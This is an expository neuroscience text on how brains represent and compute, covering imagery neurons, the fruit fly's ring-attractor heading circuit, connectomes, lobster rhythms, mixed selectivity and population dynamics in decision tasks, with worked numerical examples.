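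The patients looked at hundreds of pictures, and some later closed their eyes and imagined objects they had seen. Particle.news' *Imagining Objects Reactivates Some of the Same Neurons Used to See Them* reports 16 patients and more than 700 neurons in total, with six patients in the imagery task. Of the 107 axis-coding neurons recorded during imagery, 43 became active again. Wadia says in Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that they did so with "roughly equal strength". Their responses still followed the weighted sums, and the team could use them to reconstruct the imagined objects. The team could also tell from the activity whether a person was seeing or imagining an object.

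This is more informative than finding that the same area is active in both cases, because it shows a rule relating activity to objects that still holds when the object is absent. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, describe it as rare evidence from single neurons that imagery reactivates a perceptual code. The result doesn't show that imagery repeats the whole process of seeing. Dijkstra, Mostert and colleagues (2018), in *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception*, measured the magnetic fields of people's brains and found that imagery shared activity with the stages of perception from about 160 milliseconds after a picture appears, but not with the earliest stages. Researchers still disagree about how closely imagery resembles perception, and Bradford (2026), in *Imagination is not just replaying what we see and hear*, reports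 newer findings that differ from previous work.

The reactivated neurons also may not represent a mental image. According to *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, activity in this part of the brain can partly reflect what people know or remember about an object, especially if they think about it in words. Someone who thinks the word "animal" without picturing one might reactivate neurons that respond to features animals share. The results would be harder to explain this way if the weighted sums also predicted differences between, say, two dogs.

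Imagining an elephant in a pink dress takes more than reactivating a picture from earlier in the session, because the brain has to combine things it may never have seen together and change one part, such as the trunk, while leaving the others alone. Wadia and colleagues' code could describe the resulting objects, but it doesn't explain how the brain gets from one to the next. The team doesn't yet know what triggers the reactivation and, according to Caltech, plans to look for the source of that signal.

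### Facchin's objection

Many neuroscientists would say that the ring represents directions because it resembles them, as a map resembles a city. The philosopher Marco Facchin disagrees. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has yet observed a *structural representation*, meaning one that represents something by sharing its structure, in the activity of any brain. The argument uses four conditions from another philosopher, Paweł Gładziejewski:

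- The parts of the representation correspond one to one with parts of the thing it represents, and the relations between the parts match too.
- This resemblance guides action, so that a better match makes success more likely.
- It can guide action even when the thing isn't affecting the system.
- The system can detect its own errors.

A paper map of Tokyo meets all four criteria. It has the same layout as the city, helps you get around, lets you plan a trip while you are in Buenos Aires, and shows its errors when you get lost.

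Facchin first rules out the responses of single neurons, because there is no obvious way to divide one neuron's response into parts that match the parts of an object. The next candidates are areas of the cortex that are laid out like maps, such as the area that receives touch signals, where neighbouring cells mostly deal with neighbouring parts of the body. But if you could move the cells around while keeping their connections, the animal would presumably behave as before, so the layout itself doesn't guide action. Place cells in the hippocampus avoid this problem, because what matters there is which cells activate which others, whatever their position in the tissue. They fail the first condition instead, because the same cell may respond to a place, a smell and the timing of an event, and a map isn't much use if one dot on it stands for several things.

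A different objection applies to the ring and the torus. They are sets of *possible* states, and a brain can be in only one of those states at a time. A paper map shows Paris and Rome together, but the same cells never produce the activity for north and the activity for east at the same time. Facchin concludes that the complete ring is only a way for scientists to summarise what the brain does, and that it can't be part of a mechanism because it isn't in the brain.

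Defenders can answer the complaint about one-to-one matches by matching directions to whole patterns of activity instead of single cells. This match is very close in the waking thalamus. They can also argue that the ring's organisation can be physically present without all its states occurring together. The marble machine's toggles never show all eight settings at once, but the wood and see-saws that determine their order are always there. Connections between neurons could determine the order of the ring's states in the same way. Mechanisms usually work through a series of states. For example, opening is part of how the sodium pore works, even though the pore is never open and closed at once.

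Facchin denies that connections are structural representations because a neural network usually stores many things in the same connections, which again rules out a one-to-one match. This objection is reasonable for a network that stores thousands of memories, but less convincing for the fly's compass circuit, which seems to track a single angle and is small enough for researchers to check its connections directly.

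With this reply, the defenders no longer claim that the brain contains something like a paper map, only that it contains a circuit whose possible states are organised like directions. Facchin accepts that this kind of resemblance might help determine what each state represents, but wouldn't call the set of states a structural representation. Part of the dispute is therefore about the term "structural representation". The ring and the torus already fit the working definition of internally realised structure, which doesn't require them to represent anything.

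Recordings from sleeping animals can't show that the activity guides action, a condition that has to be tested by experiment. The evidence from the monkeys' hidden journeys comes closer, but it is still a correlation between activity and behaviour. A direct test would be to shift the activity a quarter of the way round the ring in an awake mouse in the dark, and check whether the mouse then heads for home 90 degrees off course.

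## Wiring diagrams and the fly's sense of direction

Experimenters can run something close to this test in fruit flies, because they can use light to create activity at a chosen place on the fly's ring. They can also look up the cells' connections in a *connectome*, a map of the synapses in all or part of a brain. The neuroscientist Timothy Behrens, interviewed in *Reverse engineering neural circuits; success stories from computational neuroscience* (Mitchell, 2026), counts the fly's heading circuit among the systems in which the field has made real progress. He thinks it helped that the problem is fairly simple, and that heading is so basic to survival that evolution may have built the solution into the wiring.

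### A bump that follows the fly

Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), held a fly's head still under a microscope and let the fly walk on a ball that floated on air. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on the screen around it rotated as if the fly had turned. The fly's *compass neurons* contained a protein that glows when a cell is active. These neurons' branches fill the wedges of a doughnut-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, and only one patch of neighbouring wedges glowed at a time. This bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned the ball.

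The bump wasn't simply a picture of what the fly saw. It was about 85 degrees wide for a scene with several objects and 82 degrees for a single stripe, though a picture of several objects should have been wider and more complicated than a picture of one. When the fly saw two identical stripes on opposite sides, there was still only one bump, which occasionally switched between its two alignments with the stripes. The same wedge also stood for different directions in different flies, so you could tell from the bump how far a fly had turned, but not which way it was facing.

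In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, although errors built up. When the fly then stood still, the bump almost always stayed in place, sometimes for more than 30 seconds, which is about a hundred times longer than a lingering glow could explain. As in sleeping mice, something inside the brain must have kept the activity going.

### A ring of eight cells

The likely mechanism is the ring attractor that theorists had proposed for mammals. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a version simple enough to work by hand. Take eight cells, one for each compass point. Each cell's activity moves towards its input, or towards zero if the input is negative:

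*input* = 2.41 − *total activity* + ½ × sum of (cos *d* × *activity*).

The 2.41 is a steady drive to every cell, and subtracting the total activity gives every cell the same broad inhibition. Both are convenient choices for this example. The last term adds up the signals from all eight cells, where *d* is the angle between the sending and receiving cells. Cells therefore excite themselves and their neighbours, and inhibit cells on the far side of the ring.

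Suppose that the fly faces north and the cells have the activities in the second column.

| Cell | Activity | Last term of the input | Activity it moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| North-east, north-west | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| East, west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South-east, south-west | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| South | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The north cell, for instance, gets 0.5 from itself and 0.25 from each of its two neighbours, which adds up to 1. The total activity is about 2.41, so the drive and the broad inhibition cancel. Every cell therefore keeps its current activity, and the bump stays where it is. If all the activities doubled, the inhibition would outweigh the drive and shrink the bump again.

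A bump halfway between north and north-east is the average of the north bump and the north-east bump, with activities of 0.85 in the north and north-east cells and 0.35 in the cells on either side of them. It also sustains itself, as does any other mixture of the two, so eight cells can hold any direction, including those that fall between two cells.

To move the bump, the circuit needs connections that are shifted to one side. When the fly turns clockwise, these might raise the input to the north-east cell from 0.71 to 1.06 and lower the input to the north-west cell from 0.71 to 0.35. The bump then moves towards north-east until the turn ends. Theorists suggested such an arrangement long before anyone found it. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identifies cells that do this in the fly. Some send the compass neurons' activity back to the ellipsoid body shifted clockwise,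 and others send it back shifted counterclockwise. The activity of these cells also depends on how fast the fly is turning.

The ½ in the formula has to be exact. If it were a quarter larger, the bump would slide to the nearest of the eight compass points whenever the fly stopped, and very slow turns wouldn't move it at all. Noorman and colleagues proved that a ring of only four cells can avoid this fault if its connections have exactly the right strength. Researchers had assumed that no small ring could. Small rings do tolerate less noise and less error in connection strength than large ones.

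Real flies seem largely free of this fault. Seelig and Jayaraman had seen the bump fail to follow very small or slow turns, which is one symptom of it, but Noorman and colleagues found no sign of it in several flies walking in darkness, and the bump didn't tend to settle at particular positions. It isn't clear that exact tuning is the reason, because the neurons may have other properties, left out of the model, that keep the bump steady.

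### Placing a bump with light

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested whether the compass neurons only display a heading that some other circuit works out. They made the neurons sensitive to light in tethered flying flies and shone a laser on one part of the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one faded. When the laser went off, the new bump settled at a normal size and either stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly. If the neurons had only been a display, the original bump should have come back.

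The ring of eight cells behaves in the same way. Suppose light creates a bump at south twice as strong as the one at north. The total activity triples to about 7.2, and the input to the north cell falls to roughly 2.4 − 7.2 − 1 = −5.8, which shuts it down. Once the light is gone, the south bump shrinks to the usual size.

The bump's slow drift is also evidence against a simple competition in which the strongest cell wins, because the bump would then sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away. Kim and colleagues found that making the bump jump 90 degrees took about as much laser power as making it jump 180. This fits excitation that reaches only close neighbours and inhibition that is equal everywhere, and it counts against the smooth cosine in the worked example as a literal description of the fly. But Noorman and colleagues found that rings with other patterns of connections can also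 hold any direction.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the bump seldom followed the flies' turns in darkness, perhaps because a tethered fly gets no normal signals from its halteres, small organs that sense rotation. Placing a new bump also had little effect on what the flies did, so the experiment can't show that they use the bump. In 2019, Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues came closer to showing this in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal to guide oriented navigation*. They briefly rotated the bump while flies were walking on a straight course, and the flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring it back. Kim and colleagues' flies may have reacted so little because they were in the dark and had no course to keep.

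*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Abbott and Maimon) describes the circuit that probably makes the correction. The circuit compares the fly's heading with a goal direction and signals a left or right turn.

### Adding vectors

A fly doesn't always travel in the direction it faces, since it can walk sideways and the wind can push it off course. In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) showed flying flies a field of moving dots that simulated travel in different directions. In the fan-shaped body, next to the ellipsoid body, they found a second bump that follows the fly's direction of travel instead of its heading.

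The fly works out this direction by adding four vectors, or arrows, which point 45 and 135 degrees to the left and right of its heading. The length of each arrow depends on how much the fly is moving in that direction. A group of neurons represents each arrow as a wave of activity across the fan-shaped body. The position of the wave's peak gives the arrow's angle, and the peak's height gives its length. Adding these waves is the same as adding the arrows.

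Suppose a fly faces north while the wind carries it due east. In a simplified version, the arrows pointing north-east and south-east each have length 0.71, and the other two have length 0. The table gives activity relative to a baseline at four places across the fan-shaped body.

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave for the north-east arrow | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wave for the south-east arrow | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
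| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum peaks at east, the direction the fly is travelling. If the fly turned to face east and still drifted to its right, every wave would move a quarter of the way along and the sum would peak at south.

*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that the circuit needs four arrows because its neurons can only pass on a signal by becoming more active. Two would be enough if each could also point backwards.

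The wiring determines the angles. All four groups start with a copy of the heading bump, but their fibres end an eighth of the fan-shaped body's width to the left or right of the position that matches the heading, a shift of 45 degrees. Two of the groups connect to the far ends of the cells that do the adding, half the width away from where those cells send their output. This adds another 180 degrees and produces the two backward arrows. When Lyu and colleagues shifted the four waves by these angles and added them using the heights they had measured, the sum matched the position of the real bump without any fitted parameters.

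They then interfered with the arrows. Exciting the neurons for the two backward arrows turned the travel signal about 180 degrees away from the heading, and so did silencing the neurons for the two forward ones. When they blocked the compass neurons' output, the travel bump remained but no longer followed a landmark. Knowing only that these cells matter for navigation wouldn't have been enough to predict any of these results. One limitation is that, for technical reasons, the team recorded a closely connected type of cell instead of the one that does the adding. Another is that in most of these experiments it had to exclude about 70% of the flies because they flew poorly. But a parallel study by Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022), *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, located the same computation in the fan-shaped body.

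The wiring also bears on which coordinates an insect uses to find its way home, a question Vickerstaff and Cheung couldn't settle from behaviour. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* favours models that store the way home in geocentric coordinates, partly because the layout of the fan-shaped body suggests them. The wiring shows how a fly could store the way home like this, but doesn't establish that it does.

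### How far the explanation goes

Hu and colleagues' questions about what each part does and how the parts' roles fit together have the best answers here, out of the five they ask. The compass neurons hold the heading, the shifted connections update it, and the four groups of neurons turn it into a direction of travel. In each case, researchers have measured the activity, traced the connections, and changed the activity with the expected result. Findings about single connections, groups of cells and the whole ring also agree, so the circuit looks like the right thing to study.

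There is good evidence that the fly uses the information, though most of that evidence comes from tethered animals. *Coordination through Inhibition* adds an experiment in which freely moving flies had to remember a direction. Disrupting the cells that stabilise the bump and disrupting the cells that move it impaired the flies' behaviour in different ways.

It is less certain whether other animals use the same mechanism. *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, which compares flies with locusts, describes the internal layout of the central complex as highly conserved across insects. Mice seem to have a similar ring, but nobody has mapped the connections between their head-direction cells. Shai could still use this mechanism, because one can describe it without mentioning flies.

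Some of the fly's connections are also still in doubt. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* reports strong support for the link from the shifting cells to the compass neurons, but the link back may run through a third type of cell.

Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, draws a bolder conclusion about the vector circuit: "The synaptic wiring is the computation, and the connectome was the proof." The agreement between the predicted angles and the anatomy is impressive, but Lyu and colleagues knew what to look for in the anatomy because they had recorded the waves, and they still had to manipulate the neurons to test the idea. A wiring diagram can also leave out the strength of the connections, which is the only difference between a ring of eight cells that can hold any direction and one that can hold only eight.

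### Signals that don't follow the wires

The roundworm *C. elegans* has the most thoroughly studied connectome of any animal. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, activating one neuron reliably affected the other.

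Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other. But in many directly connected pairs, the second neuron reliably failed to respond, and some neurons responded strongly to others with which they had almost no connection. The team also simulated the worm's nervous system from its wiring diagram, but the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. Its predictions remained poor even after the team adjusted the strength of every connection, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, to fit the measurements.

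One reason is that neurons can also signal without wires. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it affected many other cells, including three types that, according to the simulation, should not have responded. In mutant worms that can't release certain chemicals outside synapses, these three responses shrank or disappeared. The chemicals are mostly small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue until they reach a cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way, sometimes in less than a second. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* offers a draft map of such signals, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have receptors for it.

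The worms were immobilised and came from an engineered strain that moves much more slowly than normal worms, so their signals may have been unusual. Drifting chemicals may matter less over the longer distances in a large brain. Part of the mismatch could also come from the simulation, which relied on assumptions about how quickly each neuron responds. But those assumptions can't explain the directly connected pairs that showed no response, because finding those pairs didn't require a simulation.

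None of this overturns the account of the fly's compass, which never relied on wiring alone. It does show the risk of inferring a less familiar circuit's function from its wiring diagram. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses the fly's wiring to predict that activity is largely confined to small, independent groups of neurons, but says that perturbations are needed to find out how far signals actually spread.

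### Different circuits with the same rhythm

A lobster's stomach has a filtering section, the pylorus, whose muscles move in a steady rhythm. A pacemaker fires a burst of spikes, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, which fire as they recover.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a lobster has to set the strengths of these connections. They simulated a circuit of three cells, with five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP, six of PY, and five or six possible strengths for each of seven synapses. This gave 20,250,000 circuits. They compared the circuits' rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts.

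The rhythms of 452,516 circuits, or about 2%, fell within the normal range on all 15. These circuits had little else in common. Two of them produced almost identical rhythms even though every strength the team compared differed at least threefold between them. Every combination of cell versions could produce a normal rhythm, and every synapse but one could have any of the strengths tested. The synapse from LP to PY had to be weak or absent, and it is weak in real lobsters too.

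Circuits with identical synapses could also behave quite differently. In some the rhythm was normal, in some PY fired before LP, and in others only LP fired, with no rhythm. The differences came from properties of the cells, such as how long they keep firing once inhibition ends. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of 100 such models, found that the rhythm withstands changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties. This limits what can be inferred from a connectome, which shows synapses but not those properties.

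These are simplified models, and Prinz and colleagues note that fewer of the circuits might pass if they also had to work when other chemicals alter the neurons, as happens in a real lobster. Even so, the result bears on what an explanation should look like. A list of one lobster's synaptic strengths might be wrong about the next lobster, but the account of a pacemaker that inhibits two followers, which then recover at different speeds, applies to both.

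### What to add to a wiring diagram

A wiring diagram is much more useful if you also know what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with the connections of 64 cell types from the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. It had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The team didn't know how fast each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. Neurons of the same type shared the same values, which left only 734 unknown numbers. The team set them by training the network to detect motion in videos, without any recordings from flies.

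The team trained 50 of these networks and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. They also identified the fly's two best-known families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the cells that send them signals don't favour any one direction of motion.

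Networks with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still did well on brightness, but they poorly predicted which cells respond to which direction. Networks that learned the task but knew only which cell types connect, without the detailed pattern, also made poor predictions. The wiring and the task therefore each supplied information that the other lacked. This supports Krakauer and colleagues' view that researchers should know what a circuit does before they try to explain how. The method is limited by its need for that knowledge. Scientists had known for decades that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but for most circuits nobody could name the task so confidently.

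Recordings can help where the task is unknown. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of simulated networks with identical connections. One network represented a real brain. The other started with different properties for its individual neurons, and they trained it to reproduce the first one's activity. They found that identical wiring often did little to make the two behave alike, but that matching the activity of a small subset of neurons could make the rest match too. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes the same pattern in theoretical work on connectomes, where one wiring diagram allows many kinds of activity and recording a few neurons can be enough to identify the real one.

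## Recordings of whole populations of neurons

In the fly's heading circuit, researchers can identify a group of neurons and say what it does, but this is much harder in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. There, a single neuron's firing may depend on what the monkey sees, what it is looking for and what it is about to do, and another neuron may combine the same things differently. Some neuroscientists have concluded that cognition should be explained by the joint activity of many neurons rather than by single neurons.

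### The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views

In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer described two views of how the brain produces cognition. They thought most of the field held these views without stating them. The *Sherringtonian* view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between neurons. On this view, particular neurons likewise produce cognition by transforming signals and passing them to other particular neurons. One example is the usual account of the moving-dots task, in which LIP neurons add up signals from MT neurons.

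The *Hopfieldian* view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how large networks can compute through their joint activity. It describes that activity as a point moving through a *state space*, which has one axis for each neuron. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the mouse's ring in this kind of space. A Hopfieldian explains a decision as movement through the state space towards one of two regions, each of which stands for a choice. Barack and Krakauer note that many individual LIP neurons don't add up evidence, although the accumulation appears when researchers combine the neurons' activity.

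Single neurons and populations matter on both views, but the views differ on which comes first in an explanation. A window breaks because the ball was fast and the glass was brittle. The molecular structure of the glass answers the further question of why it was brittle. Barack and Krakauer, who favour the Hopfieldian view, think that neurons and their connections similarly explain why a population's activity moves as it does, and that this movement explains cognition.

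Barack and Krakauer also want a stricter definition of representation than most neuroscientists use, one that requires, among other things, that a representation can occur without its usual cause. It isn't enough for cells in a monkey's visual cortex to respond to pictures of aeroplanes. The same activity should also be able to occur when there is no aeroplane, for example when a person plans a trip or talks about last summer's holiday. They wrote that this kind of evidence had yet to be gathered for object representations, but Wadia and colleagues' recordings of people imagining objects have since provided some.

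This is close to what Shai wanted for the person in the dark room, but it doesn't favour either view, because the fly's bump of activity also persists in the dark and is best explained by particular cells and connections.

Barack and Krakauer also argue that the Sherringtonian view would need too many circuits. A person can wave for help or wave hello with the same movement. If each meaning needs its own neuron and its own pathway to the arm, the number of pathways soon becomes enormous. But this argument only works against someone who thinks that single neurons carry all the meanings, and Barack and Krakauer themselves say that Sherringtonians can accept codes spread over many neurons.

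Grid cells are a problem for the Hopfieldian view because a single one carries clear information about where an animal is. Barack and Krakauer answer that a correlation with position doesn't show that the cell computes anything. Grid cells can emerge when an artificial network learns to keep track of its position, so their regular firing may be a by-product of how the whole network solves the task. That is possible, but the torus that Gardner and colleagues found in grid cells' joint activity could equally result from specific connections between the cells.

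A second problem is that the brain has dozens of regions connected by specific pathways, which would be strange if the wiring didn't matter. Barack and Krakauer reply that the wiring helps explain what each population does, but is only a second-level explanation of cognition. They also suggest that Sherringtonian explanations may suit older structures such as the spinal cord, while newer, more flexible areas need Hopfieldian ones.

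Which level comes first seems to depend partly on the question. "It has a ring of stable states" is a good answer to why a fly can remember its heading in the dark. But to explain why the ring can hold any direction instead of only eight, you need to know how strong the connections are.

### Mixed selectivity

Arguments for studying populations often start with "exclusive or", the rule for the half adder's ones light. Suppose a mouse gets water for licking when it hears a tone or sees a light, but not when the two come together. One of its neurons responds to the tone and another to the light. A downstream neuron multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total passes a threshold.

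No choice of weights will make this neuron follow the rule. The tone cell and the light cell must each be able to push it over the threshold alone, so together they push it even further over, when it should stay silent. Adding a third cell that responds only to the tone and light together solves the problem. The downstream neuron can then weight the first two cells by 1 and the third by −2, and fire when the total is above 0.5.

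| Situation | Tone cell | Light cell | Cell for both | Total | Lick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

In the state space of the first two cells, the four situations are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two "yes" corners from the two "no" corners. The third cell adds a dimension and moves one corner out of the square's plane, so a flat surface can separate the "yes" corners from the "no" corners. Of the 16 ways to sort the four situations into "yes" and "no", the downstream neuron can learn 14 with two cells and all 16 with three.

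The third cell has *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, meaning its response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. A cell that only added the tone and the light wouldn't help, because the downstream neuron can already add them.

Some single neurons can compute "exclusive or" by themselves, so the example doesn't prove that cognition requires populations. Barack and Krakauer argue that a brain with a dedicated circuit for every such rule would need far too many circuits. With a varied population, a downstream neuron can learn a new rule by changing its weights.

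Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. A monkey saw two pictures, one after the other. In one version of the task, it then saw another pair and reported whether the pairs matched. In the recall version, it had to pick out the original two from three pictures, in the right order. A decoder could identify the task type or the pictures from neurons with a simple preference for one of them. It could still do so after the team removed these preferences and left only the neurons' responses to combinations. For instance, a neuron might fire more in the recall task than in the other task after one picture, but less after a different picture. It then has no preference for either task on average, but it can still help a decoder that also has information about the picture.

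The team then estimated how many dimensions the activity had from the number of different yes-or-no sortings a decoder could learn. The activity had fewer dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, and this difference depended on the nonlinear mixed responses. Barack and Krakauer treat this as a prime example of a Hopfieldian explanation, in which the monkeys made mistakes because their neural activity had too few dimensions for the task.

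*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a study of mice, makes it less likely that inattention could explain both the monkeys' mistakes and the loss of dimensions. The mice had to combine two visual cues by an "exclusive or" rule to decide which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. The mice took about as long to finish both kinds of trial, so they probably hadn't lost interest when they made mistakes. Both the monkey and mouse findings are correlations, because neither team altered the mixed responses to see whether mistakes followed.

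More dimensions aren't always better, either. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal activity at first contained detailed information about the numbers and their order, but the decision occupied only a few dimensions. This let a decoder recognise "same" and "different" for pairs of numbers it hadn't been trained on. A separate cell for every pair would have allowed many rules but wouldn't have helped with new pairs. The study also found neurons selective for only one thing, so not all prefrontal neurons have mixed selectivity. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found nonlinear mixed selectivity more often in prefrontal cortex than in parietal areas, including LIP.

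### Ignoring motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues gave two monkeys a harder version of the moving-dots task. The dots were red and green, and a cue told the monkey whether to judge their main direction or main colour, so the same display could require opposite choices. Strong motion had a large effect on the monkeys' choices when they judged motion and little effect when they judged colour.

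The leading hypothesis was that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. To test this, the team made 388 recordings from single neurons and 1,014 from small clusters, in and around an area that helps to control eye movements. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the choice, motion, colour and cue, so the team combined the recordings into one state space and looked for directions in it that corresponded to each of the four.

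As a monkey decided, the activity moved gradually along the choice direction. Motion also pushed the activity sideways, along a separate direction, but this shift was gone by the time the dots disappeared. Surprisingly, the shift was of similar size whether or not motion was relevant. Strong motion that the monkey ignored even had a larger effect than moderate motion that it used. The directions for motion and choice also stayed much the same whichever feature the monkey was judging. Colour gave the same result in one monkey, but in the other the team couldn't rule out early filtering of irrelevant colour.

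So the same signal seemed to reach the prefrontal cortex in both cases but change the choice in only one. To find a possible explanation, the team trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task. They specified what it should output but not how to compute it, and the trained network's activity moved through state space in much the same way as the monkeys' neural activity.

In each context, the network had a *line attractor*, a row of states along the choice direction. Without input, activity stays wherever it is on the line, so its position records the running total of evidence. An input pushes the activity off the line, and it then settles back, perhaps at a different position.

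Suppose a pulse of rightward motion immediately pushes the activity one unit along the line towards "right" and one unit off it. When motion is relevant, the activity moves another unit towards "right" as it settles, so the pulse adds 2 to the total. When colour is relevant, it moves one unit back instead, so the pulse adds nothing. In general,

*lasting change* = (*s*₁ × push along the line) + (*s*₂ × push off the line).

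The two weights *s*₁ and *s*₂ form the *selection vector*, which is (1, 1) when motion is relevant and (1, −1) when colour is relevant. The connections are the same in both cases, but the cue moves the activity to a different part of the state space, where those connections have a different effect. The real network has many more dimensions but follows the same rule.

This elegant mechanism would have been hard to guess from single neurons, and researchers could look for it in any network. But it was only a how-possibly model of the monkeys, meaning one that shows how their brains might work. The network's activity also stayed off the line until the input ended, whereas the monkeys' activity had returned to the line by then, perhaps because the sensory signals weakened once the monkeys had decided.

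### Rats that solve the same task differently

In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues, including Mante and Sussillo, found a flaw in the case for that mechanism. The earlier method of analysing the network could not have detected a change in its inputs. With a different method, they trained 1,000 networks and found that most did rely mainly on changing the selection vector. But they could also build networks that relied on other mechanisms, and these produced paths through state space much like the monkeys'. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from the network's resemblance to the monkeys which mechanism the monkeys used.

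The team proved that if the line has the same direction in both contexts, every solution combines three kinds of change. The table shows how far one pulse moves the activity along the line in a simple example of each. The first number is the immediate movement and the second is the total after settling.

| What changes between contexts | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse |
|---|---|---|
| The selection vector | 1, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
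| The part of the input off the line | 1, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| The part of the input along the line | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 |

If the input along the line changes, relevant and irrelevant pulses differ at once. Otherwise the difference takes time to develop. An animal that needs this time should therefore give too much weight to irrelevant pulses that arrive just before it decides, while an animal that separates the pulses at once should treat early and late ones alike.

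To test this, Pagan and colleagues trained rats to listen to rapid pulses of sound, which were high or low and came from the left or right. A cue told the rat whether to judge pitch or location. All the rats learned the task well. The team then recorded 3,495 neurons in seven of them and found that the difference between the neurons' responses to relevant and irrelevant pulses appeared quickly in some rats and slowly in others. It could even appear quickly for pitch and slowly for location in the same rat.

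As the theory predicted, the neural measure was negatively correlated with how the rat weighted early and late pulses (a correlation of −0.73). The team took the neural measure from the first half of each sound and the behavioural measure from the second half, so shared pulses could not explain the correlation. Seven rats is a small sample, but theories of population activity rarely predict how individual animals will differ in their behaviour.

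An explanation based on an average rat might therefore describe no actual rat. The method also can't distinguish the mechanisms in the first two rows of the table, because they produce the same movement along the line. The difference affects where to look in the brain, since a change in the selection vector happens within the circuit that makes the decision, whereas a change in the input could come from a sensory area. The monkeys' data are similarly ambiguous. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted these data equally well with a model that changes the circuit's own dynamics and one that slightly changes its inputs.

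### Finding a circuit in the population

A Sherringtonian would reply that some pattern of connections has to hold the activity on a line attractor and change how it settles. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) say in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that population activity often has a simple structure, but that finding the corresponding structure in the connections remains a challenge. The Transmitter cautions that the structure researchers find can also depend on their method of analysis.

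In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025), Langdon and Engel tried to infer the connections from the activity. They assumed that the mixed responses of many neurons come from a hidden circuit of eight nodes, two each for the cue, motion, colour and choice. Each node is a pattern of activity across all the neurons, and each neuron can take part in several patterns. A computer adjusted the patterns and the connections between nodes until the circuit both reproduced the recorded activity and performed the task.

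They first tried this on artificial networks of 50 units that had learned to judge motion or colour. In the circuit they recovered, the node for "judge motion" inhibited the colour nodes, and the node for "judge colour" inhibited the motion nodes. Theorists had designed circuits of this kind by hand before Mante and colleagues' results seemed to rule them out.

The method had used only the network's activity, so Langdon and Engel could check the result against the network's actual connections. They translated these into connections between the eight patterns, and the result closely matched the recovered circuit (a correlation of 0.89). They then weakened the inhibition from "judge motion" to the colour nodes by making small, coordinated changes to connections throughout the network. As the small circuit predicted, colour began to influence the network's choices when the network should have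 been judging motion. They also found that 200 trained networks fell into three main groups, with inhibition of irrelevant signals in all three.

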